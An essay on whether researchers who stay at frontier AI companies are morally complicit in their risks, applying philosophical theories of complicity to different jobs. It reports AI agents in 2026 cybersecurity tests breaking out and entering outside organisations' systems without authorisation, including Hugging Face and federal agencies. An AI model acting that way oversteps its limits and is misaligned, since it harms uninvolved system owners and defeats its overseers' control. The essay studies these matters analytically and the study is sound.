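# Moral and legal responsibility of researchers who stay in frontier AI companies to steer them

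## Who is being judged, and for what

Some people who build the most capable AI systems believe these systems could cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction, but stay in their jobs because they hope to make the outcome better. Do they share responsibility for what their companies produce? Moral philosophers and courts have considered this question before, in cases involving officials who served bad governments and scientists who worked on weapons.

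The question reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton with a mathematics degree, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, images and code. In posts on X, which TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes at length, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the developers themselves sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Most reports date the announcement to Tuesday 8 September, though some date it to the Monday or the Wednesday.

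Before leaving Anthropic, Coxon took his worries to his managers and considered a move to safety work, Mint reported. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he made that move a week before he resigned. But "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race," he reportedly said. Complicity is responsibility for taking part in, or contributing to, a wrong for which someone else is mainly responsible. Coxon applied the word to safety work, which people usually give as the respectable reason for working there. He said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety, and To Vima reports that he found its efforts earnest. His complaint was that no company can responsibly build AI that outperforms people across a range of tasks unless governments step in or the whole industry slows down together.

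Two of Coxon's colleagues responded publicly and stayed at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making a system's behaviour match what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct about what the staff believe, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. He thought the risk from present models was low, but worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic and wrote in a personal capacity, said that developers continue because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing less responsible rivals. He gave another reason for his own work: "I hope my work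 will reduce the chance of these extinction-level bad outcomes."

All three thought the danger was real, but they made opposite choices. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, takes Hubinger's reply to mean that he finds the reasoning about the race good enough to keep working. That may be true, but nothing in Hubinger's quoted words supports it. He gave no reason for staying, and Marks used the race to explain what developers in general do.

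Marks is therefore the clearest example of an insider, meaning an employee who thinks the company's work is dangerous and stays to influence it. Coxon was hardly one for most of his career. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a former colleague remembers him as a "normal researcher", and Coxon told the newspaper he had assumed governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary. He came close to being an insider in his last week or so on the job, but decided against it.

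### The companies and the jobs

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Pretraining produces a model's raw ability. Later training shapes how it behaves, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward signal for doing what its trainers want. The company then tests the model, sells access to it, and uses it to help build the next one. Olson's *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* describes a television interview in which Coxon remarked on how strange it was to do so little programming himself, since AI systems now did so much of it.

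An employee's contribution depends heavily on the job. Coxon's former colleague Will DePue described him as "building the brain", which someone else then trained to behave. Good pretraining work makes a model more capable, which is what people who fear these systems are worried about. According to the Hindustan Times, a friend once tried to persuade Coxon to leave pretraining for that reason, but he stayed.

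Alignment researchers work on how models behave. According to Marks in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits 'We Do Not Yet Have A Plan'*, their methods can only nudge models in a better direction, and the industry's tentative plan is to develop AI that can align its successors better than people can align today's systems. The work is meant to reduce danger, but a model that reliably does what its user wants is also a better product, and revenue from better products funds larger models. Nobody has measured how much this commercial effect offsets the reduction in danger.

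Other staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team under Logan Graham does this. Policy staff draft the company's positions and present them to lawmakers. One person may do some of both. Graham appeared before the New York City Council on 5 October 2026 along with Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Senior managers decide what to train, when to release it and when to stop.

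The events of 2026 fit poorly with a ranking common in discussions of AI careers, which orders these jobs from dirty (pretraining) to clean (safety).

### Responsibility, blame, justification and excuse

Suppose a man takes his neighbour's car without asking and dents it. He is morally responsible if he knew roughly what he was doing and could have done otherwise, because it is then fair to ask him to answer for it. Blaming him goes further, since it means judging that he did wrong and that his answer is not good enough, and usually resenting it a little.

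A man who took someone else's car may have a justification or an excuse. If his child was bleeding badly and no ambulance could come in time, he has a justification, which means that taking the car was right in the circumstances and he should do the same again. If a new medicine had left him so confused that he thought the car was his, he has an excuse. An excuse lessens or removes the blame, but the act was still wrong, and nobody would advise him to repeat it.

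Legal liability means that a court can punish someone or make them pay, and either liability or blame can exist without the other. In some legal systems, the father with the bleeding child still owes his neighbour for the dent, although no sensible neighbour would blame him. If he had instead watched from his window as the handbrake slipped and the empty car rolled towards a wall, and said nothing, the neighbour would have good reason to blame him but probably no case under English or American law.

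Marks's reason for staying has the form of a justification. If his work lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than his presence raises it, then taking the job was right and he needs no forgiveness for it. But the reason has to be true, or at least well founded, and hope alone is not enough. In the same way, the father is justified only if his child is actually bleeding or he has good grounds to think so.

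Insiders have a harder time finding excuses. The most common excuse is ignorance, but an insider by definition believes the work is dangerous. The subject isn't hidden from other staff either. In ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), Coxon guessed that a conversation about the big risks comes up a couple of times a week wherever one sits in the company. Pressure is the other familiar excuse, but here it is mostly the prospect of losing salary and shares, which people rarely accept as an excuse for serious wrongdoing. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, though he kept his equity in OpenAI.

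### Harm already done

The question of an employee's responsibility arises only if the company does something wrong. The principal wrong is the wrongful act or risk that the company brings about and that an employee may share in. "What AI companies are doing" is too vague to be a principal wrong, because an employee may be closely involved in one of the possible wrongs and have little to do with another.

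The strongest case is the break-ins by AI agents, which are models that act on computer systems by themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal cybersecurity test, two of its models had exploited vulnerabilities and compromised part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three versions of Claude had got into the systems of three organisations, also during tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports both disclosures. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in the week Coxon left, and Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, includes several federal agencies among those whose systems agents entered without authorisation.

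So this wrong has happened. The organisations had not agreed to serve as targets, and a break-in wrongs the owner even when the intruder takes nothing. Who is at fault is disputed. Anthropic said, according to the Free Press Journal, that the incidents reflected the models' own reckless reasoning. A commentary in Salon rejects blaming the models. It argues that people wrote the models, own the machines and designed the tests, so a model that escapes its test exposes a failure by the tester. The commentary bases this partly on the claim that language models do not think, but the argument does not need that claim. An owner is responsible for a loose dog whatever the dog was thinking, and in Anthropic's case somebody left the models a way out. From what is public, this looks like carelessness, which is still a fault, though a lesser one than intent.

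The break-ins also cast doubt on the ranking of jobs. They happened during cybersecurity evaluations, which companies run to find dangerous abilities before the public is exposed to them. The people most directly involved in these harms were those who set up and supervised the tests. Pretraining researchers, who had supplied the ability, were less directly involved. Whether that makes them less responsible depends on what complicity requires.

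### Misleading the public

Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he hears the same people express fear in private. If he is right, the public is judging the industry on softened statements, and the people who make them are wronging those who rely on them.

The record does not support a charge of outright concealment. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed a 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to The Bhutanese. Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe, according to Gizmodo, and he rejects the label of whistleblower.

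It is harder to judge whether company staff deceive people when they reassure them about safety. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that company staff told officials at the New York hearing that they were laser-focused on safety. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's commitment to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Olson answers that the company is not slowing down, and that it recently refused a British AI security agency access to its latest model for testing. Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some evaluations after the summer's break-ins, which counts against her view. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports evidence in her favour: OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it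 had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable released system. A promise about priorities becomes deceptive when the person who makes it knows that the company will not keep it, and nobody has produced evidence of that knowledge, so for now the deception is alleged but unproven.

The Salon commentary raises the opposite accusation, suggesting that talk of extinction makes the product seem more impressive and helps attract investment. Both accusations could be true of different people at the same company. They apply most readily to policy and communications staff, while an alignment researcher who says publicly what Hubinger said can make a good case that they are doing the reverse.

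### Imposing a risk on people who did not agree to it

The most serious charge concerns deaths from a superintelligence, and none have occurred. Hubinger thinks today's models carry little risk of that kind, but if he is right about the coming decade, the companies are already building towards a system that could kill people who never had a say in it.

Taken at face value, a one-in-ten chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths. The one-in-ten estimate is one man's judgement, but not an unusual one. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. The estimate also covers AI from every source. The risk that one company adds could be small, or even negative if a careful company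 displaces a reckless one. Anthropic has argued along these lines that a slowdown which lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

Can a risk wrong people if no harm follows? Suppose a man puts one bullet in a ten-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and she never learns of it. Most people will say that he wronged her, because he treated her life as his to gamble with. A sceptic can reply that her life went as it would have gone anyway, so she has no complaint. On this view, we should condemn his character, or the general practice of behaving like that, which the law rightly punishes to deter it.

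The sceptic has a better argument from everyday life. Anyone who drives to work puts pedestrians at a small risk without asking them. If every risk imposed without consent were a wrong, people could hardly do anything without wronging others. Those who think that imposing a risk can wrong someone therefore need to explain why the man with the revolver does wrong and the commuter does not. They usually point to the size of the risk, whether the people exposed to it share the benefits and impose similar risks in return, what precautions were taken, and whether a public authority has set the rules.

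By that measure, the companies do poorly on the insiders' own account. The risk they estimate is enormous by the standards of any technology that governments license, and ordinary people impose no comparable risk on AI developers in return. Hubinger says there is no plan yet for precautions against the systems he fears. The companies also have little public authority for what they are doing. The United States has no federal AI regulations, and the agreement that President Trump signed with the companies in September 2026 is voluntary and largely lets them police themselves. Coxon's objection that a private company should not launch such a gamble is fundamentally about authority. The companies have a partial answer, since an elected administration wants them to continue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". The administration's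 support gives the companies some defense with American voters, but none with the rest of the world.

Julie Menin, the speaker of the City Council, asked the companies how likely the worst case was. Dwyer, representing OpenAI, said that she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She said companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that they can keep them under human control. If she is right, imposing even a 1 per cent risk is wrong whether or not disaster follows, and the remaining dispute is over whether anyone can make that case. Coxon told the same hearing that nobody yet knows how to control any AI system.

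Another reason to settle the matter before the harm occurs is that extinction would leave nobody to complain, sue or collect damages. A rule that recognised a wrong only after the harm could therefore never be applied to extinction.

### The view that there is no such wrong

Many people reject the premise of the charge. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Trump has called fears of AI a "hoax" and that a senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop". Objections that give reasons are more useful. Amjad Masad, chief executive of the software company Replit, told Olson that he doubts the "intelligence explosion" the fear depends on, because bottlenecks will take years to clear and agents will not be that much better than people. The computer scientist Andrew Ng once compared the fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.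 On these views, the real dangers are nearer and smaller (Olson lists cybersecurity, privacy and human agency), and the companies impose the kinds of risk that societies ordinarily tolerate and regulate.

Masad's forecast may prove right. Ng's comparison now looks weaker, because it depends on the problem being remote, and agents from two companies have escaped from their tests into other people's systems. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote in September that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. The escapes and Christiano's assessment make it hard to treat the chance of extinction as negligible without further argument, though they don't show that extinction is likely.

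Others accept some risk and say that the benefits outweigh it. Company representatives told the Council that their systems already improve people's daily lives, and those who want faster development think that wide access to powerful models will reduce the dangers. The strongest form of this argument appeals to the interests of the people at risk. Someone with a disease that better AI might cure could reasonably accept a small chance of disaster, and delay also leads to deaths. But the patient would be accepting that risk for everybody, including people who would refuse it. The argument also depends on the odds, since it is persuasive if the chance of disaster is one in a million but would need much more support if it is one in ten.

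Even if the sceptics are right about the danger, that does not clear everyone. The break-ins are wrong on any view of extinction. Blame also depends on what a person believed and had reason to believe when acting. An employee who shares Masad's doubts after looking honestly at the evidence has at least an excuse if the doubts turn out to be mistaken. Hubinger and Marks do not share those doubts, so they do not have that excuse. A man who thinks there is a one in ten chance that a gun is loaded, and fires it at a stranger anyway, is still to blame if the gun was empty. People who believe in the danger and stay can therefore rely only on the justification that the odds are better with them there than without them.

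## How a researcher can share in a wrong done by a company

Whether pretraining researchers share responsibility for the break-ins depends on what ties a person to a wrong that an organisation commits. Some philosophers think it is enough that the person meant to take part. Others require that the person's work helped to cause the wrong. A third group treats complicity as a matter of degree and weighs several factors. All of them would blame a getaway driver, but they disagree about people who do a small part of a large organisation's work, as almost everyone at a frontier AI company does.

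### Taking part in a joint project

In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) holds every airman who took part in the 1945 bombing of Dresden accountable for the firestorm. The size of the raid makes this a hard case. About 1,000 Allied aircraft carried 8,000 crewmen, and the fire probably killed 35,000 civilians without bringing victory any closer, according to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk he gave on the book. If 999 planes had flown, just as many people would have died. Each crewman could therefore truthfully tell a survivor that he had made no difference and could not have prevented the raid. Most people grow up believing that they are accountable only for harm they made a difference to and could have controlled. On that view, none of the 8,000 crewmen is accountable for Dresden.

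Kutz argues that when people act together, anyone who intentionally takes part is accountable for what the group does, whether or not their own share changed anything. He bases this accountability on what he calls a participatory intention, an intention to do one's part in something that people do together. A navigator who plots the bombers' route to Dresden has that intention, whatever he feels about the plan.

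Someone with this intention is accountable in some form, but the form depends on what they did, their relationship to the victims, and who is responding to them. The writer who reported the talk would not accuse a single crewman of homicide, but he would think a crewman morally defective for saying that he didn't care about Dresden because he had not changed the death toll. Such a man owes at least regret and self-scrutiny, and perhaps some work for peace with Germany after the war.

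An employee of an AI company can easily cross the threshold for sharing in its wrongs, because she has joined a formal organisation and accepted a part in its work. A pretraining researcher intends to help produce the next model. If producing it wrongs people, she is answerable for that wrong even if the training run would have gone ahead without her.

The extent of the joint project is harder to determine. In the introduction to *Complicity*, Kutz mentions a burglar whose partner turns violent after they had agreed that nobody would get hurt. The break-ins of 2026 were similar in one way, since nobody at the companies had planned to attack an outsider. Attacking Hugging Face was not anyone's project, but if the staff's joint project was to train a capable model and test its hacking skills, then a foreseeable accident during a test belongs to that project.

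Rival companies in a race are not engaged in a joint project, which complicates Coxon's sense of being complicit in "the race". The account of Kutz's talk describes a similar case on the Washington Beltway, where everyone drives too fast and at least one person dies every day. An average driver adds nothing to the danger, and one who slowed down might even add a little. The drivers aren't acting together, and Anthropic and OpenAI aren't either, in the relevant sense. Kutz's principle can hold Anthropic's staff accountable for what Anthropic does, but they would be accountable for what OpenAI does in response only if their work helped to cause it.

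### Contributing through someone else's act

In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) argues that every accomplice is a cause. Someone who pays a hitman brings about a death, but the hitman is the killer. Gardner thinks accomplices differ from principals, who commit the wrong themselves, because accomplices make a difference through what principals do. He allows that a principal can be a collective, such as an industry, whose members are its accomplices.

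A person can help cause a wrong that would have happened anyway. If a man lends a burglar tools that the burglar could have managed without, Gardner still counts the lender as having contributed, because the tools helped with that burglary. If the burglar had ignored the tools, the loan would have been a failed attempt to help, which may be wrong but isn't complicity. So a researcher's contribution depends on whether anyone used her work. If her improvement went into the released model, she contributed to what the model does, even if someone else hired in her place would have made the same improvement. If her idea failed in a small trial and the team dropped it, that idea contributed nothing.

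On Gardner's view, a person can also contribute to a wrong by failing to prevent it. He thinks that everyone has reason to care about wrongdoing, whoever commits it, but that most people are badly placed to stop strangers from doing wrong and so do better to look after their own conduct. An insider has chosen a position from which she is better able to stop a company's wrongs. If a safety researcher could have stopped a badly designed test by speaking up but kept quiet, then by Gardner's reasoning her silence may make her an accomplice, while a professor who had never heard of the test would bear no responsibility for it.

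Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replied with the case of the American government lawyers whose memoranda after 2001 cleared the way for abusive interrogations. He thinks the administration was so determined that much of the abuse would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused to sign. Some of it may have happened before they wrote anything. He finds little basis for saying that they caused the abuse, but he holds them complicit because they gave the policy legal cover. In a particular case, he requires only potential causation, meaning help of a kind that could have made a difference. Kutz would therefore count someone who gave a burglar a spare set of tools as complicit even if the burglar never used them, while Gardner would not.

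The example of the lawyers' memoranda is less damaging to Gardner than Kutz suggests. Interrogators who feared prosecution had reason to rely on the memoranda, and if they did, the lawyers helped them, just as tools help a burglar who could have managed without them. The memoranda written after the interrogations support Kutz better. Gardner sets aside cases of covering up or profiting from a finished wrong, and he could answer that these are wrongs of another kind. In an organisation that pools its employees' work, most of what people do has some effect, so the two philosophers will usually reach the same verdict, but they disagree about work that had no effect.

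A researcher may also object to the word "intentionally", saying that she joined to do interesting mathematics and never meant to be part of a gamble with other people's lives. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, answers this objection by widening Kutz's principle so that people are to blame for a collective harm if they knowingly participate in it, again whether or not they made a causal contribution.

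### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora, who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin, a philosopher at the Australian National University, think that asking whether someone is complicit settles very little (*On Complicity and Compromise*, 2013). In a 2017 précis of the book, also titled *On complicity and compromise*, they define complicity as a causal or potentially causal contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. They separate it from two things that people confuse with it. Those who carry out a wrong together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility. Someone whose involvement could have had no effect is not complicit, though they may have done something shabby.

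How much blame an act of complicity earns depends on four factors: how bad the principal wrong is, how far the contributor is responsible for contributing, how much they contributed, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, gives the formula in symbols (with asterisks for the multiplication signs):

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

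CB is the blameworthiness of the complicit act, RF is the responsibility factor, BF is the badness of the wrong, CF is the size of the contribution, and SP is the shared purpose. CB measures *pro tanto* blame, which is blame before it is weighed against the good that the act did.

Lepora and Goodin measure blame by adding two products. Responsibility is a factor in both, so a person with no responsibility bears no blame. Responsibility requires that the person acted voluntarily and knew, or could and should have known, both that they were contributing and that what they contributed to was wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but bears no blame, because he had no real choice. The size of a contribution depends on how central it was, how close it came to the wrong in the chain of causes, whether anyone could have reversed it, and whether the contributor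 helped make the plan. Shared purpose adds to the blame, but without it the first product remains, so Lepora and Goodin can blame somebody who disliked the whole enterprise but knowingly helped it.

The shared-purpose term in the formula does not shrink when the contribution is tiny or the wrong is minor, so an enthusiast who did almost nothing can score as high as a reluctant person who did a great deal. That is defensible as a judgement of the two people, but strange as a measure of their part in the wrong.

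Lepora and Goodin apply their approach to the refugee camps that formed around Rwanda after the 1994 genocide. More than two million people fled the country. Soldiers and militiamen who had carried out the killing went with them, took control of the camps in Zaire, Tanzania and Burundi, and used the refugees as human shields. Aid agencies could reach the sick and hungry only through these men. The UN refugee agency hired 300 people to police the camps and let the camp leaders choose them. It also asked for lists of people who needed food, and militia leaders drew up the lists, which made it easy for them to steal the food.

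Lepora and Goodin call the agencies complicit because they knew, or could and should have known, that their supplies strengthened the militias. The agencies did not plan the abuse or carry it out, and most of their staff hated it, but Lepora and Goodin say that good intentions do not protect anyone from blame for what they bring about. They also think that some of the help was right, because at the height of the cholera epidemic, which killed tens of thousands of people in the camp at Goma, the value of medical care outweighed the wrong of helping the militias. Where the wrong outweighed the good, they think the agencies should have stayed out.

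The camp doctor is the closest case in this literature to the alignment researcher. Both do work that is good in itself, and an organisation they distrust takes some of the benefit. Two differences count against the researcher. The researcher takes assignments from the company and helps carry out its plans, whereas the doctor never worked for the militias. The doctor could also see within days whether her patients lived, but nobody can point to a catastrophe that an alignment researcher prevented.

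### Scoring three jobs

Three insiders at a frontier AI company might be a pretraining researcher, an alignment researcher, and a policy spokesperson who presents the company's views to lawmakers and the press. The wrong in question is imposing a risk of catastrophe on people who did not agree to it. No company wants a catastrophe. A company takes the risk in order to have the most capable system before its rivals do, so that is the relevant purpose.

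| Factor | Pretraining researcher | Alignment researcher | Policy spokesperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong | High | High | High |
| Responsibility for contributing | High | High | High |
| Size of contribution | High | Medium | Low |
| Shared purpose | High | Low | Medium |

Badness and responsibility are the same for all three researchers, because they contribute to the same wrong, took their jobs freely, and by assumption know what is at stake.

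The pretraining researcher contributes most because she adds to the ability that people fear, and nobody can take a better training method away from the company once it exists. Her daily work aims to make the model more capable, and she succeeds at her job when the company gets what it wants, even if she says she wants influence rather than capability. A junior member of a large team might deserve a rating of medium for contribution.

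The rating for an alignment researcher's contribution is an average over very different projects. His purpose is to prevent the disaster, and he might be glad if the company built less. The spokesperson's contribution is rated low because one more testimony rarely changes what a company trains. It would be high if she helped to defeat a law that would have stopped a dangerous training run. Her purpose is rated medium because her job is to win acceptance for the company's plans, whatever she privately thinks of them.

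Putting numbers into the formula shows how much the result depends on these judgements. If high counts as 1, medium as ½ and low as ¼, the pretraining researcher scores 2, the maximum, while the alignment researcher and the spokesperson both score ¾. Most of the alignment researcher's score comes from what he contributes, and most of the spokesperson's comes from what she wants. A small change to either one's ratings would break the tie, so the table supports ranking the pretraining researcher highest but gives very little support for any ranking of the other two.

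The three accounts differ most about the spokesperson. Suppose she testifies against a safety law and the lawmakers pass it anyway. Kutz would still hold her accountable, because she did her part in the company's project. Lepora and Goodin could still count her testimony as a contribution, because it might have tipped the vote in other circumstances. Gardner would call it a failed attempt to help, which is not complicity. If the law had failed by one vote, all of them could call her complicit.

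Theorists of complicity disagree about what to call the alignment researcher. Gardner would settle at least some questions of justification before calling anyone an "accomplice", so a researcher whose presence really does prevent something worse may not be one. Lepora and Goodin would say that he is complicit and may be right to be. On Kutz's view he is already complicit, and the remaining question is what he owes. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* offers an alternative to Kutz that focuses on the researcher's professional role rather than his intentions, and that role can depend on the principles of the organisation he works for. If that is right, private disagreement does little to weaken his connection to what the company does, because the role of alignment researcher at Anthropic can't exist without Anthropic.

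The distinction between justified complicity and no complicity makes little difference to whether a researcher should stay, but it matters if things go badly. A researcher who was justified and never complicit need only say that he did the right thing, but one who was complicit for good reasons still took part in an evil, even if it was the lesser one, and owes the people it harmed an explanation of what he did.

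The order of the jobs depends on the wrong. If the spokesperson tells lawmakers something she knows is false, she is a principal, because her statement is itself the deception. The engineer who wrote the misleading slide for her is the accomplice.

The pretraining researchers' best defence for the break-ins is ignorance. They contributed substantially, since a weaker model could not have got in. But they probably had no way of knowing that another team's test had a gap. If so, they bear little responsibility and almost no blame. This defence gets weaker with every disclosure. After four incidents, a researcher who gives the same testers a more capable model can hardly claim that nobody could have known.

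### Whether safety work contributes to the danger

Rating the alignment researcher's contribution as medium needs a better defence, because many people who stay would rate it at zero or below. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, would rate it higher. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which these companies say they are trying to build.) He argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help engineers turn those models into products, and that research into dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. He adds that looking serious about safety makes it easier for a company to recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to the public.

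The point about products is the hardest to deny. After pretraining alone, a model continues whatever text it receives, and few customers would pay for that. Models learned to follow instructions through training on human judgements of their answers, a method that alignment researchers did much to develop. Habryka claimed that such work might help safety a bit but that its primary result is billions of extra dollars for companies that build ever larger models. He was replying to Eevee🔹 (2023), *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (EAs), who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He offered no measurement, but the work surely does bring these companies more money.

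80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, has listed jobs at frontier AI companies on its job board, describing them as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems. Ellen complained that some of the jobs were ordinary product engineering. 80,000 Hours took one down but kept most of the rest, replying that some jobs outside safety can still be the best step for some readers. This is some evidence that a reputation for safety brings in people who would not answer an advertisement from an arms manufacturer. It is unknown how many of them go on to make models more capable.

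Safety staff could either reassure regulators or worry them. They reassure regulators when they let the company speak for them. The assurances that company staff gave the New York City Council, for example, would not be believable if the company had no safety team. But Hubinger is also on the safety staff, and his public reply to Coxon is unlikely to have reassured anyone.

The counterargument is that the work also lowers the risk. If Anthropic is even partly right to blame its models' reasoning for the break-ins, a model that reliably respected the limits of its task would have stopped when it found itself on the open internet. 80,000 Hours has also argued that much of the work that makes models more useful, including aligning existing ones, probably does not make them more dangerous.

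In the refugee camps, the good (medicine) and the harm (stolen supplies) were different in kind. Safety work both raises and lowers the chance of the same disaster, so its effects can in principle be added up. To use invented figures, suppose that a company without alignment researchers would release one powerful system with a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The researchers cut the chance to 6 per cent, but their work also makes the system sell, and the revenue pays for a second system just like it. If the two systems fail independently, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 1 − 0.94², or 11.6 per cent, so the researchers have made things worse. If they had cut each system's chance to 4 per cent, the total would be 7.8 per cent, an improvement on the original 10.

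Safety work therefore almost certainly contributes to the product, but its contribution to the danger varies by project. Knowing only that a researcher works on safety is not enough to assess their responsibility. Making a chatbot more helpful has a large commercial effect and may do little to prevent the disasters that insiders fear. A method for catching a model that deceives its trainers would probably sell fewer subscriptions, and it could give managers a reason to delay a release.

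### Seeing the danger and refusing to look

The responsibility scores are based on the assumption that all three people see the danger. Many of their colleagues do not, and some deliberately avoid seeing it. In the discussion under Eevee🔹's post, Søren Elverlin described meeting a developer from Anthropic at a party who put the chance of a catastrophe at 50 per cent. According to Elverlin, the developer worked on making models more capable and did not seem to have given safety much thought. This is one man's memory of one conversation, but it describes a recognisable state of mind, in which a person holds a belief but never considers it when making decisions.

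Lepora and Goodin do not excuse avoidable ignorance. They judge people by what they could and should have known, where "should" covers whatever was worth the time and effort of finding out. People are not at fault for missing what they had no way of discovering, but a frontier AI researcher does not have that excuse, since colleagues talk about the danger. One of the nurses in the Rwandan case told a reporter "I close my eyes and I treat people", but in Lepora and Goodin's view her organisation could not plead ignorance, since it was well aware of what the militias were doing. Kutz also extends accountability to people who "fail or refuse to see" how their work adds to a collective harm, though he treats them as a problem case.

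A researcher who believes there is a one in ten chance that the work will kill everybody, and who stays without a good reason, seems worse than a colleague who hasn't thought about the risk. The first researcher is knowingly risking other people's lives.

But only a researcher who has thought about the risk can justify her work by its effect on that risk. Gardner points out that people can justify an act by the harm it prevented only if they acted in order to prevent that harm. Two alignment researchers may do identical work that lowers the risk equally. If one took the job to lower the risk, while the other took it for the salary and avoided thinking about the risk, only the first can offer the reduction as a justification, because the second achieved it by luck.

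An insider who looks into whether the company is doing wrong is therefore less to blame than a colleague who refuses to look, provided she has sound reasons for what she does next. Without such reasons, she is more to blame. Refusing to look is still not safer, because someone who avoids the question has usually guessed the answer and has also made sure that she will never be the one to raise the alarm.

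### Whether to stigmatise the staff

In 2025, contributors to an online forum about AI risk argued over how to treat people who work at frontier AI companies. One wanted them to be openly stigmatized as immoral. He wrote that if the companies really are gambling with everyone's children, people who say so but stay friendly with the staff will look as if they don't believe it. He argued that ordinary people judge other people and have little interest in judging impersonal competitive pressures. In his view, a decade of polite conversation had failed, and the salaries were high enough to make employees ignore their consciences. He wanted safety staff denounced along with the rest, but said they could regain their standing if they left and told the public what they had seen.

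Several people who thought the work just as harmful refused to call the workers evil. One would tell an employee directly that the work was evil, but thought that condemning the person would end any chance of gradually changing their mind. Another said that most staff at the big companies were contributing to the worst atrocity in history and were morally responsible for it. He still doubted that many of them were bad people, since most would behave decently in another job. He had in mind something closer to negligence than malice, like a decent driver who doesn't check the mirror. An alignment researcher at OpenAI joined the discussion and said he worked there precisely because he took the risk seriously. He predicted that stigma would not work, and a comparison with Adolf Eichmann had left him unwilling to talk to the people who made it.

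They were arguing about different questions: whether someone shares responsibility for a wrong, whether they are a bad person, and whether shunning them would do any good. The answer to one doesn't settle the others. Kutz separates being accountable from the particular response a person deserves, and lets that response vary with who is making it. A stranger whom the company has put at risk may be entitled to an anger that would be out of place in a colleague who took the same salary for years. The OpenAI researcher's prediction about himself is also evidence that, while stigma may deter people from joining, those already inside can stop listening.

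Negligence means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. The term may fit a colleague who would not look, but not an insider who has noticed the risk. An insider who then helps to impose that risk is either justified or reckless, and recklessness is worse than negligence.

Writing only about safety staff, Eevee🔹 argues that it is better to criticise the companies than the individuals, and to be kind to anyone who is trying in good faith. Eevee's reasons are that outsiders cannot see why somebody took a job, people rarely respond well to unsolicited advice, and nobody knows which strategy for making AI safe will succeed.

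Most of the replies were unfriendly. Larks said he would tell a friend not to drive home drunk even if the friend hadn't asked for feedback. Another commenter, levin, argued that people show good faith by how they respond to criticism, so a rule against criticising them removes the best evidence of it. He mentioned FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after its founder took customers' money. Habryka added that a company can label almost any job as safety work.

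Eevee🔹 is right that an outsider should ask before condemning, since a job title reveals little about what someone contributes or why. But we normally treat a career choice as private because we assume it mostly affects the person making it. An insider defends taking the job by saying it makes everybody safer, so anybody may reasonably ask him how he knows.

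## The argument that someone worse would do it instead

Most insiders would answer that someone worse would otherwise be doing the work. They may mean that if Anthropic stopped, a less careful company would build the same technology anyway, or that if a researcher turned down a job there, a less careful person would take it.

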